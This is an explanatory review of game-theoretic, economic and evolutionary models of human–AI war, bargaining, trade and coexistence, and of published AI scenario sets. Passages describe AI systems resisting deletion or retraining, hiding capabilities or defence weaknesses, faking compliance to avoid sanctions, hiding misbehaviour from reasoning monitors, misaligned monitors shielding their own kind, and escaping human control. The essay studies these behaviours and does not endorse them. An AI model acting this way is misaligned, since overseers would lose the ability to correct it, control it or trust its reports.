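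Uncertainty about who would win would not by itself cause a war, since both sides might be equally unsure and settle for an even split. Goldstein therefore gives reasons why their estimates would differ. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may assume that an AI will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with it. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

A superintelligence might judge its odds of winning a fight very accurately, but it would still have to convince people that it was right. It could prove its strength by revealing a weakness in their defences, for instance, but they would then fix the weakness. It might therefore prefer to keep the weakness secret and let people underestimate its strength.

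The commitment problem arises because AI keeps getting more powerful. Developers can improve it with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly help to design better AI. Goldstein compares this to cases in which a state attacked a rival to stop it from growing stronger, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are especially dangerous.

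Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to an off-switch, it would become weaker and less able to hold humans to the deal. If humans let it improve itself a little, it would become stronger and could demand more. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the land also gains a military advantage.

A war might also be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out. If several people must all guess the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to choose 1. Enemies similarly stop at a river or refrain from using nuclear weapons because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would have many such limits in common. An AI might have no civilians of its own that humans could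 spare in return for the safety of human civilians, and its data centres might stand inside human cities.

His remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Governments could also publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a group of computers, so both sides knew what they would lose by attacking. Elsewhere he suggests making AIs so different from each other that they would struggle to act together. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI territory, because a state of their own would give AIs the means to coordinate.

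Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says this kind of analysis does not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the ants can do almost nothing to harm them in return. A reader commenting on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, his LessWrong introduction to the paper, similarly objects that an AI catastrophe might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. That comparison would fit a superintelligence that had nothing to fear from humans. An early superintelligence that still relied on human power stations and chip factories would have more reason to bargain, but humans would also be most tempted to attack it.

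### Legal rights and trade

Regular trade might give both sides a reason to avoid fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument depends only on how AIs behave, so it would apply even to systems with no feelings.

They begin with today's law, under which an AI is property and the company that owns it can delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so if the AI's goals differ from the company's, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. An AI that could plan ahead would foresee this and have a reason to resist. It would also expect governments to side with the company, so it might try to disable humanity. A shutdown would therefore benefit the company but expose everyone to the risk of retaliation.

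Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, a side earns 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If the other side attacks, it earns 1,000 by attacking back and 0 by staying peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and earn 1,000 each, although they would have earned 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the best choice for each player leads to a worse result for both.

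Only the order of the figures matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack brings a large advantage and that each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. They accept that other games could describe the situation, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expected deletion. A right not to be deleted could keep the peace, but small changes in the payoffs can undo it. In one version of the game, an obedient AI with this right gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting its work. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving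 it alone, so no concession would work. The AI would also have grounds to doubt that humans would honour the right, because they would lose something for as long as they did.

Humans and an AI could both gain from trade. For example, the AI could invent a vaccine in return for time on human-owned computers, to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, either side could take what it wanted and give nothing in return. A court could enforce a small deal like this, but not a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the AI broke it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want many small exchanges to replace a single contest for everything.

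In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, or about four and a half years at one a day, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. Property rights would let an AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue would protect it from having to trade under threat. Once it had something to lose, fines and other penalties could also deter it.

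Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not always prevent war, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914. The evidence also comes from groups of humans, none of which was about to become vastly more capable than the others.

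The model's result depends heavily on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, saying that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, no number of exchanges is enough, because even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. The total is the same if trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending for good after each exchange.

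It would be worse still if both sides knew which exchange would be their last. Each would have a reason to attack just before it, and then a reason to attack even earlier, to strike first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires an indefinite series of exchanges. A published schedule for replacing human workers with robots could make that condition hard to meet.

An AI could also keep every contract while spending its earnings on chips, robots and political influence to prepare for a war. Salib and Goldstein expect their proposed rights to do more good than harm, because the trade that enriches an AI also makes peace more valuable to it. They also think shared gains would avoid the problem of shifting power. But humans would still have to value future trade more than the chance to attack while they were still stronger. If the AI's purchases made it grow faster,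 humans would have less time to benefit from that trade and more reason to attack early.

The biggest limitation is that Salib and Goldstein set aside superintelligent systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They think some superintelligent systems might not be this strong, and that human work could keep some value for a long time. But they accept that their proposed rights would not protect humans who had nothing to offer. Humans could sell land and materials only until the AI had bought what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humans might delay this point with a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if it took over.

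### How much trust would peace require?

Even very valuable trade would not guarantee peace. In the final version of Salib and Goldstein's game, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, scoring 1,000 instead of 0. Staying peaceful is best only for a side that is confident enough that the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

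The more the trade is worth, the less confidence each side needs in the other. If lasting peace would bring each side 6,000, each would have to think the other was more than 50 per cent likely to stay peaceful. If peace were worth 14,000, just over 10 per cent would be enough. Trade could therefore make a settlement much easier, but it could not rule out a war that began from mutual fear.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) discuss a similar model by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. He argues that humans and AI could go to war even if both meant well, because for a time each might be able to eliminate the other. He proposes that humans surrender first if they think there is at least a moderate chance that the AI is cooperative. This might prevent a war, but it would give the AI the final say, and humans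 would have no way to recover if they had misjudged it.

Mossakowski and Grass find Totschnig's conclusion too pessimistic. They object that his model gives each side only one turn and two options, attack or surrender, whereas humans could show over many years that they were willing to cooperate. They want developers to treat AIs somewhat as good parents treat children, with strong guidance at first and gradually more freedom. Humans and AIs would negotiate the rules and could eventually agree on a lasting peace.

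One tool Mossakowski and Grass suggest is a neutral signal that helps both sides coordinate. Traffic lights do this for drivers, who have no reason to ignore a red light if they expect the other cars to go. Scientific risk assessments or publicly negotiated rules might do the same for humans and AIs. Mossakowski and Grass also hope for a relationship in which each side chooses what is best for the other, which game theorists call a Berge equilibrium. Each side would have to understand what the other wanted, believe that the other was trying to help and be able to detect betrayal. They concede that AI development currently meets none of these conditions.

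A long record of cooperation would be weak evidence that an AI would keep cooperating, because it might behave well only until it was strong enough to attack. Giving it more freedom in return for good behaviour could speed up the shift in power that makes bargains fail. This risk would be smaller if people could inspect the AI's goals directly, but they would then be relying more on their understanding of alignment than on bargaining.

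### What other species suggest

Other comparisons are more hopeful because the two sides coexist. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, even though the young would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. Humans could probably wipe out bees, but they would lose pollination. Divers swim away from jellyfish, and most people never think about plankton. Criminal gangs do fight, but they often divide up territory because destroying a rival completely wouldn't be worth it.

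These cases suggest that a powerful AI with its own goals might also cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also easier to get what it wanted in other ways. An AI that needed electricity might invent a better source instead of seizing power stations. It could also trade with people, because it could talk to them. Humans might gladly hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if the ants could understand the job.

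The comparison illustrates that conflict can waste effort even for a side that is sure to win, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Bees and plankton have no power to bargain, and they survive because people find them useful or want few of the resources they use. Counting the species alive today also makes peaceful outcomes look more common than they were, because it leaves out the extinct ones. Animals that got in people's way are a closer comparison, and many of those fared badly. For example, people exterminated Britain's wolves, which preyed on livestock.

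Greater ability would make every option easier for an AI, but it would also mean the AI gives up more by leaving people on their land, because better technology would let it do more with each piece. Some peaceful arrangements between species, such as keeping pets, are closer to benevolent rule than to partnership.

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needed humans would have less reason to harm them. This is plausible for an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems in a single data centre, but less so for one that always sought more land and energy.

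## Could a partnership survive once the superintelligence no longer needs humans?

Two economic models give nearly opposite answers. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Henry Thompson argues that even an ASI that cared nothing for people would usually leave them enough to keep living and working. Mohseni argues that an ASI's self-interest protects people only while they have leverage, and that if it had nothing to gain or fear from them, their protection would depend on its being aligned with them. Much of the disagreement comes from Thompson's assumption that people always produce something the ASI wants and could not get as efficiently without them.

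### Why a selfish superintelligence might hold back

Thompson imagines an ASI that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it steals the zinc whenever theft serves that goal better than buying. It buys the zinc as long as governments can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson then removes the humans' defences from the scenario one by one.

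In his next case, the ASI is too strong to punish, but equally strong ASIs rule other territories. People can move their production to a rival that takes less, so the local ASI has a reason to skim off part of the zinc and leave enough for them to stay. Suppose that stealing everything would bring it 10 units this year but only 2 in each later year, because many producers would leave, whereas skimming would bring 6 every year. If δ is the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's, skimming is at least as good when

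δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

An ASI with a δ of 0.5 or more would therefore hold back. This case requires rivals that take less and do not collude, and people who can leave with whatever makes them productive. A programmer can do that more easily than a mine owner.

If one ASI dominates everywhere, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler in secure control of a territory has a reason to tax it moderately, because he will also live off next year's harvest. The calculation is the same as before, except that a theft discourages people from producing zinc, so production falls. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, since a machine with backup copies has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire and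 make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

In the last case, the ASI has no stake in the future because it gets only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many ASIs have a weak hold on the same territory. People respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the ASI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this case from research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. If the zinc is worth 10 to the ASI and ignoring people is worth 8, the ASI will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

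So the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the ASI nor leave, and the ASI is too impatient to wait for what they could produce. This usefully corrects the idea that a powerful, uncaring machine would necessarily destroy everyone. But the two middle cases are not partnerships, because the ASI takes what it wants without compensating people, who have no say in how much it takes. Thompson calls the dominant ASI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that it might keep people as slaves, giving them health care and schooling to make them more productive. The last case, in which people threaten to produce only enough to subsist, leaves out the possibility that an ASI able to enslave them could respond by forcing them to work.

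Robots would change the calculation more drastically. If they could dig 9 units a year from the same mines, taking everything would bring the ASI 10 units this year and 9 in every later year, compared with 6 a year from skimming. No value of δ would make skimming better, and a more patient ASI would gain more from taking the mines. Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that after a theft the ASI's yearly income falls below what it could have skimmed or taxed.

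He does briefly consider a self-sufficient ASI. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people in other ways, such as by polluting, and he suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But a bribe would work only if people had something the ASI wanted, and a self-sufficient ASI may want nothing they have.

### How long trade protects people

Mohseni makes the AI's need for people a variable. People and the AI divide one unit of resources between them, and four quantities do most of the work:

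- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without humans.
- κ (kappa) is its capability, the amount of progress it makes towards its own goal with each unit of resources.
- α (alpha) is its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare.
- s is human productivity, which measures how much people can do with each unit of resources. It was 1 before the AI existed.

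In the model, people who get a share x of the resources have welfare 1 − e^(−sx), where s is their productivity. The first resources they receive therefore do them the most good. Before the AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Once the AI has made them more productive, they can reach the same welfare with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If s = 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

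An AI with no concern for people (α = 0) would leave them that quarter only if it gained by doing so. If it took everything and lost their help, it would produce κ × θ. If it left them a share x and they kept working, it would produce κ × (1 − x). The second figure is larger only if x is less than 1 − θ. With s = 4, trade can therefore keep people above their pre-AI baseline only if θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.6 the AI would give up at most 40 per cent of the resources, which is more than people need. At θ = 0.9 it would give up at most 10 per cent, which is too little. (All this assumes that people don't need a larger share just to keep their labour and institutions going.)

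This comparison does not depend on how capable the AI is. An enormously capable AI that relied on people for half of its output would still gain by giving them up to half of the resources. The danger to people who live by trade comes from the AI's independence from them, which Mohseni only assumes will rise with capability.

Even when a good enough deal is possible, people might not get it. Bargaining power, which includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit, decides how the two sides split the gains. Suppose that failed talks would cost people half of their pre-AI welfare. An AI with all the bargaining power would then offer them just enough to make them accept, leaving them with a welfare of about 0.32 instead of their pre-AI 0.63, even if it could produce nothing without them. In an example where the AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining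 all at once, trade stops keeping people above their baseline when θ is only about 0.34, although a good enough deal remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. Those figures depend on the path that Mohseni chose, but people could plausibly be getting a bad deal long before they were redundant.

As the AI comes to depend less on people, they can make up for some of their lost leverage by threatening damage. At θ = 0.9, people's work gives them leverage worth 0.1. If a conflict would also destroy 20 per cent of the AI's full potential output, their total leverage is 0.3, just above the 0.25 they need. At θ = 1, a threat to destroy 30 per cent could still protect them. But the AI would then do better if people did not exist, so the arrangement would be a truce rather than a partnership.

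The model also limits the benefit of competition between AIs, on which Thompson relies. If several AIs compete to work with people, they bid up the human share only until it reaches 1 − θ, which is what human work is worth to them. At θ = 0.9, that share is 10 per cent, however many AIs compete.

### Would people always have something to sell?

Comparative advantage is the standard economic reason to think people would never become useless. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith uses it to argue that well-paid human jobs could survive even if AI were better at every task. Suppose an hour of computing can either design drugs worth $1,000 or do the accounts of ten shops, while a human bookkeeper does one shop's accounts in an hour. The AI is ten times faster at bookkeeping, but using it for one shop means giving up $100 worth of drugs, so hiring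 the bookkeeper is cheaper at any wage below $100 an hour.

The argument depends on computing being scarce. If companies could add unlimited computing for $5 an hour, AI bookkeeping would cost 50 cents a shop without taking computing away from drug research, and a human bookkeeper could not charge more than that. Mohseni reports that Smith notes an exception: if energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve people and use their share of the energy to make more AI. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had only said plentiful jobs were possible.

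Comparative advantage guarantees that some division of labour is efficient, but it doesn't guarantee wages people could live on. Both *On comparative advantage and AGI* and *Why I'm worried about job loss* raise this objection. People might keep a few leftover tasks at a small fraction of today's pay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more bluntly that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions, which fail when conditions differ too much from those it was made for.

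In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1, but people need 1 − θ to be larger than x_h. If the AI would lose 2 per cent of its output without them (1 − θ) and they need 25 per cent of the resources (x_h), they have a comparative advantage but cannot live as well as before by trading on it. Thompson's argument has the same problem. In a footnote, he uses comparative advantage to explain why an ASI would want human zinc at all, supposing that it has better uses for its processing power than mundane work. That would be true of an ASI with fixed hardware, but less so of one that could build a simple mining robot and leave it to run unattended.

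### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck

Humanity as a whole might have leverage that most people never get to use. Suppose an AI needs crews from only one town to maintain its power plants, and ten towns have equally good crews. If one town demands a high price, another can undercut it, and the price falls until the winning town is no better off than if it had made no deal. This happens however badly the AI needs the work. Mohseni concludes that the AI's dependence protects only suppliers that nobody can undercut, such as a coalition of all ten towns or the owner of the only suitable plant.

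In a worked example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else already needs an AI with an alignment, α, of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more from a conflict. If the majority matched the small group in both respects, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5 either.

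Plans to keep AI in check by controlling chips and data centres would give the leverage to the people who hold the controls. In *AI 2040*, those are the governments with the kill switches, and their citizens would have to rely on them to share the benefits. Citizens who are easy to replace and own nothing the AI needs would depend on their government caring about them, just as humanity would depend on the AI caring about it.

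Thompson's credit case has the same weakness. It treats humanity as a single producer that can refuse to work without payment in advance. If there were many producers, each could offer the ASI slightly better terms than the others, and most of the gains would go to the ASI.

### How much would a superintelligence have to care?

At θ = 1, an AI that has nothing to fear from people gains nothing by leaving them resources unless it cares about them. Mohseni's model gives the amount of care required if the AI also has all the bargaining power. Picture people holding exactly the share that restores their baseline, and the AI deciding whether to let them have one more small piece of land. Keeping the land brings it κ towards its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. Giving it up adds s/e to human welfare, which it weights by α. It is willing to give up the land only if

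α > κ / (κ + s/e)

The table shows how this threshold changes as the AI improves. In the middle column, people's productivity stays at 4. In the last column, it starts at 4 and grows in step with the AI's capability.

| AI capability, κ | Alignment required if s stays at 4 | Alignment required if s grows with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The value of α depends on the units of the two payoffs, so only the contrast between the columns is meaningful. In the middle column, each piece of land becomes increasingly valuable to the AI while people's use for it stays the same, so only an almost perfectly aligned AI would leave it to them. In the last column, better technology helps people as much as it helps the AI, so moderate care is always enough.

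Which column is closer to the truth depends on whether the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls a goal insatiable if it makes extra resources ever more valuable to the AI, without limit, compared with their value to people who are back at their baseline. Running as much computation as possible could be such a goal, but keeping one city's trains on time could not, because more land and energy would eventually add nothing. Mohseni thinks that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever it gets. That is reasonable for food but less convincing for welfare in general, since medicine, education and entertainment could keep getting better without using much more land.

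The results depend heavily on the premise that the value of the AI's goal rises with its capability. Mohseni solved the model at 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42 per cent required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 under that premise, while none required an α as high as 0.9 without it. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities, but they suggest that building AIs whose goals can be satisfied might be as valuable as making them care more about people.

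Growth is often a reason for optimism here because people in a vastly richer economy would need only a tiny share of its resources, but growth wouldn't make an AI care about them. If the economy grew by a factor of s = 1,000, a thousandth of the resources would restore people's old standard of living. An AI that cared about them even a little might gladly leave them that much, but one that didn't care at all and had nothing to fear would still gain by taking it.

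An AI might also leave people alone because it can get everything it wants elsewhere. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had before. The partnership would end because neither side would be doing anything for the other, but people would be worse off only if the AI wanted something they used.

If people want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, even an AI with a modest goal has some reason to resist. Suppose people care equally about control and consumption, and an AI under their full control would face a 10 per cent chance of having its goal replaced. In Mohseni's model, the AI needs an α of at least 0.17 to accept their control. If better oversight raised the chance to 50 per cent, it would need at least 0.5. A partnership requires humans to keep real influence, so it would require some alignment even if a satiable AI left people with all the wealth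 they could want.

Training could also make an AI care about a stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If only half of the AI's concern tracks actual welfare, a nominal α of 0.9 is effectively 0.82.

### Mitochondria and horses

In biology, some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and they have survived inside their hosts for more than a billion years. Wheat, cattle and dogs have spread across the world because humans, a much more intelligent species, found them useful or agreeable.

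Mohseni gives two explanations for why such relationships last, and neither is encouraging for humans. Sometimes the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the one job it still needed them for. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. In other cases the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, and farmers decide which cattle breed. If humans survived on those terms, the superintelligence would rule them, whether kindly or unkindly.

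Other species protect themselves by withholding resources from partners that stop cooperating. Soybean plants house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and the plants appear to reduce the oxygen supply to bacteria that stop providing it. This works only because the bacteria need what the plant provides.

The horses illustrate how quickly usefulness can disappear, but they are a poor guide to what follows. They owned nothing, could not vote and had no part in designing the tractor, whereas people own nearly everything at present and are trying to choose AI's goals. Many people also keep horses because they like them, which is a small example of care outlasting need. However, owners decide how many horses to keep, and there are far fewer than there used to be.

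### Could caring AIs lose to uncaring ones?

Suppose the first superintelligences are well aligned. Mohseni argues that this alignment might not last if AIs come in many variants and those that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. A misaligned variant can grow faster because it keeps the resources an aligned one would leave to people.

Sanctions could reverse that advantage. A sanction is any loss that a misaligned variant suffers, such as when monitors confiscate its computing power, developers retire it or customers leave. Aligned variants survive the competition only if the expected sanction is at least as large as the share of resources they leave to people. Suppose that share is 25 per cent. If monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned variants and take half of their resources, the expected loss is 20 per cent, so misaligned variants keep 80 per cent of their resources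 on average, while aligned ones keep 75 per cent. If each type grows in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned variants that start at 1 per cent of the population would make up about 20 per cent after 50 rounds of growth. If monitors caught 60 per cent of them instead, the expected loss would rise to 30 per cent and misaligned variants would die out.

Having AIs do the monitoring is risky because misaligned monitors may not report variants like themselves. In one example, a fully aligned population would catch 90 per cent of offenders, and detection falls as misaligned AIs spread. The misaligned variants then disappear if they make up less than about 44 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. Detection might also get worse as AIs improve, since even an aligned AI could have a reason to hide its abilities from people who might shut it down.

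A few generous AIs could not easily make up for AIs that care less about people. When several AIs care about people, each benefits when the others give to people, so each has a reason to leave the giving to them. The generous ones also grow more slowly. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources cares too little, people eventually fall to their baseline share or below it.

This argument assumes that AIs that keep more resources for themselves will spread more, which doesn't describe AI today. Developers decide which models to copy, and they retire models that customers dislike, which is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection. The assumption would become more realistic if AIs owned property and ran their own data centres, as some proposals for AI legal rights would allow.

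### When would both populations survive?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study the same kind of competition but find a reason why helpful AIs might win. They group AIs into lineages that share software and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down every member at once. People then choose which lineages to repair. They define alignment as the share of a lineage's actions that help people but reduce its own growth, regardless of the AI's goals.

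Suppose that an AI gives up 10 per cent of its growth when it helps people, and that in 2 per cent of training cycles a fault shared by a whole lineage destroys every member that people don't repair. If people repair only the members that have just helped them, a lineage that never helps dies out in the first disaster, while one that always helps survives but grows slowly between disasters. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps in 2/10, or 20 per cent, of its actions. Helping acts as insurance, and it would persist even if the AIs didn't understand its benefit, because lineages that never help disappear.

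The insurance fails easily. With the same figures, it is worth nothing unless people repair helpful AIs and neglect the others with more than about 86 per cent accuracy. Even with perfect accuracy, it becomes worthless once the AIs' own repair capacity reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. If the AI population grows while the number of human engineers stays fixed, each AI can also expect less help from them.

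People might also stop doing their part. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, and people who don't check can still get most of the benefits. Lo and Zhao model checking as an inherited human trait that dies out over generations if everyone shares the benefits equally. This model fits people poorly, because they can pass a law and hire inspectors much faster than they can evolve. But taxpayers can lose interest in paying inspectors for similar reasons, especially if the AIs have caused no trouble for years.

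Both populations can keep growing only if AIs help often enough to offset the harm from their other actions. If each helpful action does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, and the influence of AI can grow without limit, at least a third of all actions must be helpful. The 20 per cent in the earlier example would fall short. Natural selection can therefore favor some helpfulness while the human population still shrinks.

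The human population then declines towards zero if the AIs can recover from disasters and outgrow people without help. If the AIs need people to repair them, a shrinking human population means fewer repairs, so disasters reduce the number of AIs and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, AIs that depend completely on people for repairs cannot drive them to extinction. These results support Thompson's optimism about dependent AIs and Mohseni's pessimism about independent ones.

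Luck can decide the cases in between. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, AIs became helpful enough to secure human growth within ten human generations. In one run that went well for people, five disasters struck the AIs during the first human generation, compared with one disaster in a run that went badly. The extra disasters slowed the AIs while people built their capacity to make repairs.

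Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters for AIs that could not repair themselves. Only 2.4 per cent produced enough helpfulness, but this rose to 36.4 per cent when people also rewarded AIs in normal times with extra resources worth 20 per cent of their growth. Like Mohseni's percentages, these are shares of the combinations tested, not odds of survival. The improvement is still informative, because rewarding AIs for good service is much closer to what customers do now than rescuing AIs after a disaster. If the rewards are accurate and large enough to make up for everything AIs lose by helping, selection favours AIs that always help.

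Heavy sanctions can encourage AIs to fake compliance, although in Mohseni's model heavier sanctions are always better. In an example from Lo and Zhao, real compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. Real compliance is an AI's best option if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's growth. Below that range an AI does better by disobeying, and above it by faking, because honest AIs risk being wrongly punished, which a good fake avoids. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment, AI models that lost reward for visible signs of misbehaviour in their reasoning learned to hide the signs and carried on misbehaving.

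If people lost the power to punish or reward AIs, helpfulness could fade quickly. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish AIs would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 training cycles, which could fit into one human generation. In other simulations the change took 12 to 45 human generations, which fits poorly with the model's usual assumption that AIs adapt at once.

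All of these results about selection depend on a population of AIs that differ from one another and compete, so they fit a multipolar world much better than a singleton. A superintelligence that had no rivals, copied itself exactly and allowed no variants would not face this selection pressure. It could keep its original goals indefinitely, whether or not they included concern for people.

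## How do the published sets of scenarios compare?

Whether an ASI has rivals matters a great deal in these models, and some sets of scenarios vary it. Others vary who controls the ASI, how fast it arrives or which country gains from it. A set can leave out an outcome simply because none of its variables would produce it.

### Where the scenarios come from

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible end states, which Conn (2017) summarises in a sentence or two each in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use the wealth and technology it produces, for good or ill. In "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals. In "descendants", AIs replace people so gracefully that people are proud of them. The list shows how differently people could live under a superintelligence. But Conn's summary gives no odds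 and little detail on how any of these worlds would come about, and none of the twelve is about rival countries that each have an ASI.

Most later sets start from variables. In March 2025 the Canadian government and the think tank CIGI held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of AI progress up to 2030, high or low human control, and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). From the 30 possible combinations, they chose five to bring out neglected security risks. In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments each control an ASI. In "Hyperpower" only one does, and in "Rogue ASI" nobody controls it. The other two scenarios have no ASI by 2030.

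The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used more variables. It listed 25 and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of each other. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether anyone has a reliable method of alignment. Each is a yes-or-no question, so the nine allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Foresight researchers call this method morphological analysis. The team discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and revised the results with outside experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios, each with more than one ending. They cover a technical plateau, the growing power of a few companies, rivalry between states and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI.

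The final set of scenarios depends heavily on which combinations the team discarded. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. It also left out worlds with powerful open models that nobody misuses, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. For worlds without an international safety agreement, the team assumed that one developer could not lead everyone by at least a year while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. That is right if the leader is American, but a Chinese leader would meet both conditions. Taken literally, the rule therefore removes worlds in which China is clearly ahead.

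Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios, including Chinese dominance, for the American research organisation RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted scenarios from existing research, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised them. Each scenario combines one of two conditions, AGI development led by a single actor or by several, with one of four results: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops.

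Pavel and colleagues accept that their two variables affect each other, and that they may have given technical factors too much weight by interviewing mainly AI experts. Their grid is also drawn from the US government's point of view. It has no separate column for a world in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, though a reader in Brazil or Nigeria might care about that outcome most.

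*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* classifies beliefs that experts have stated publicly. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds ASI first gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, ASI escapes human control and wipes people out or permanently disempowers them. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or nearly all human work, but people still own and buy things, and no country or machine overturns the existing order.

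These doctrines differ on whether AI will become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone and whether people will be able to control it. Believers in dominance think both will happen, believers in extinction think AI will become that powerful but people won't be able to control it, and believers in replacement think it won't become that powerful. No doctrine covers an ASI that escapes control but treats people well. The researchers acknowledge that the doctrines aren't sharply divided and that many experts hedge between them.

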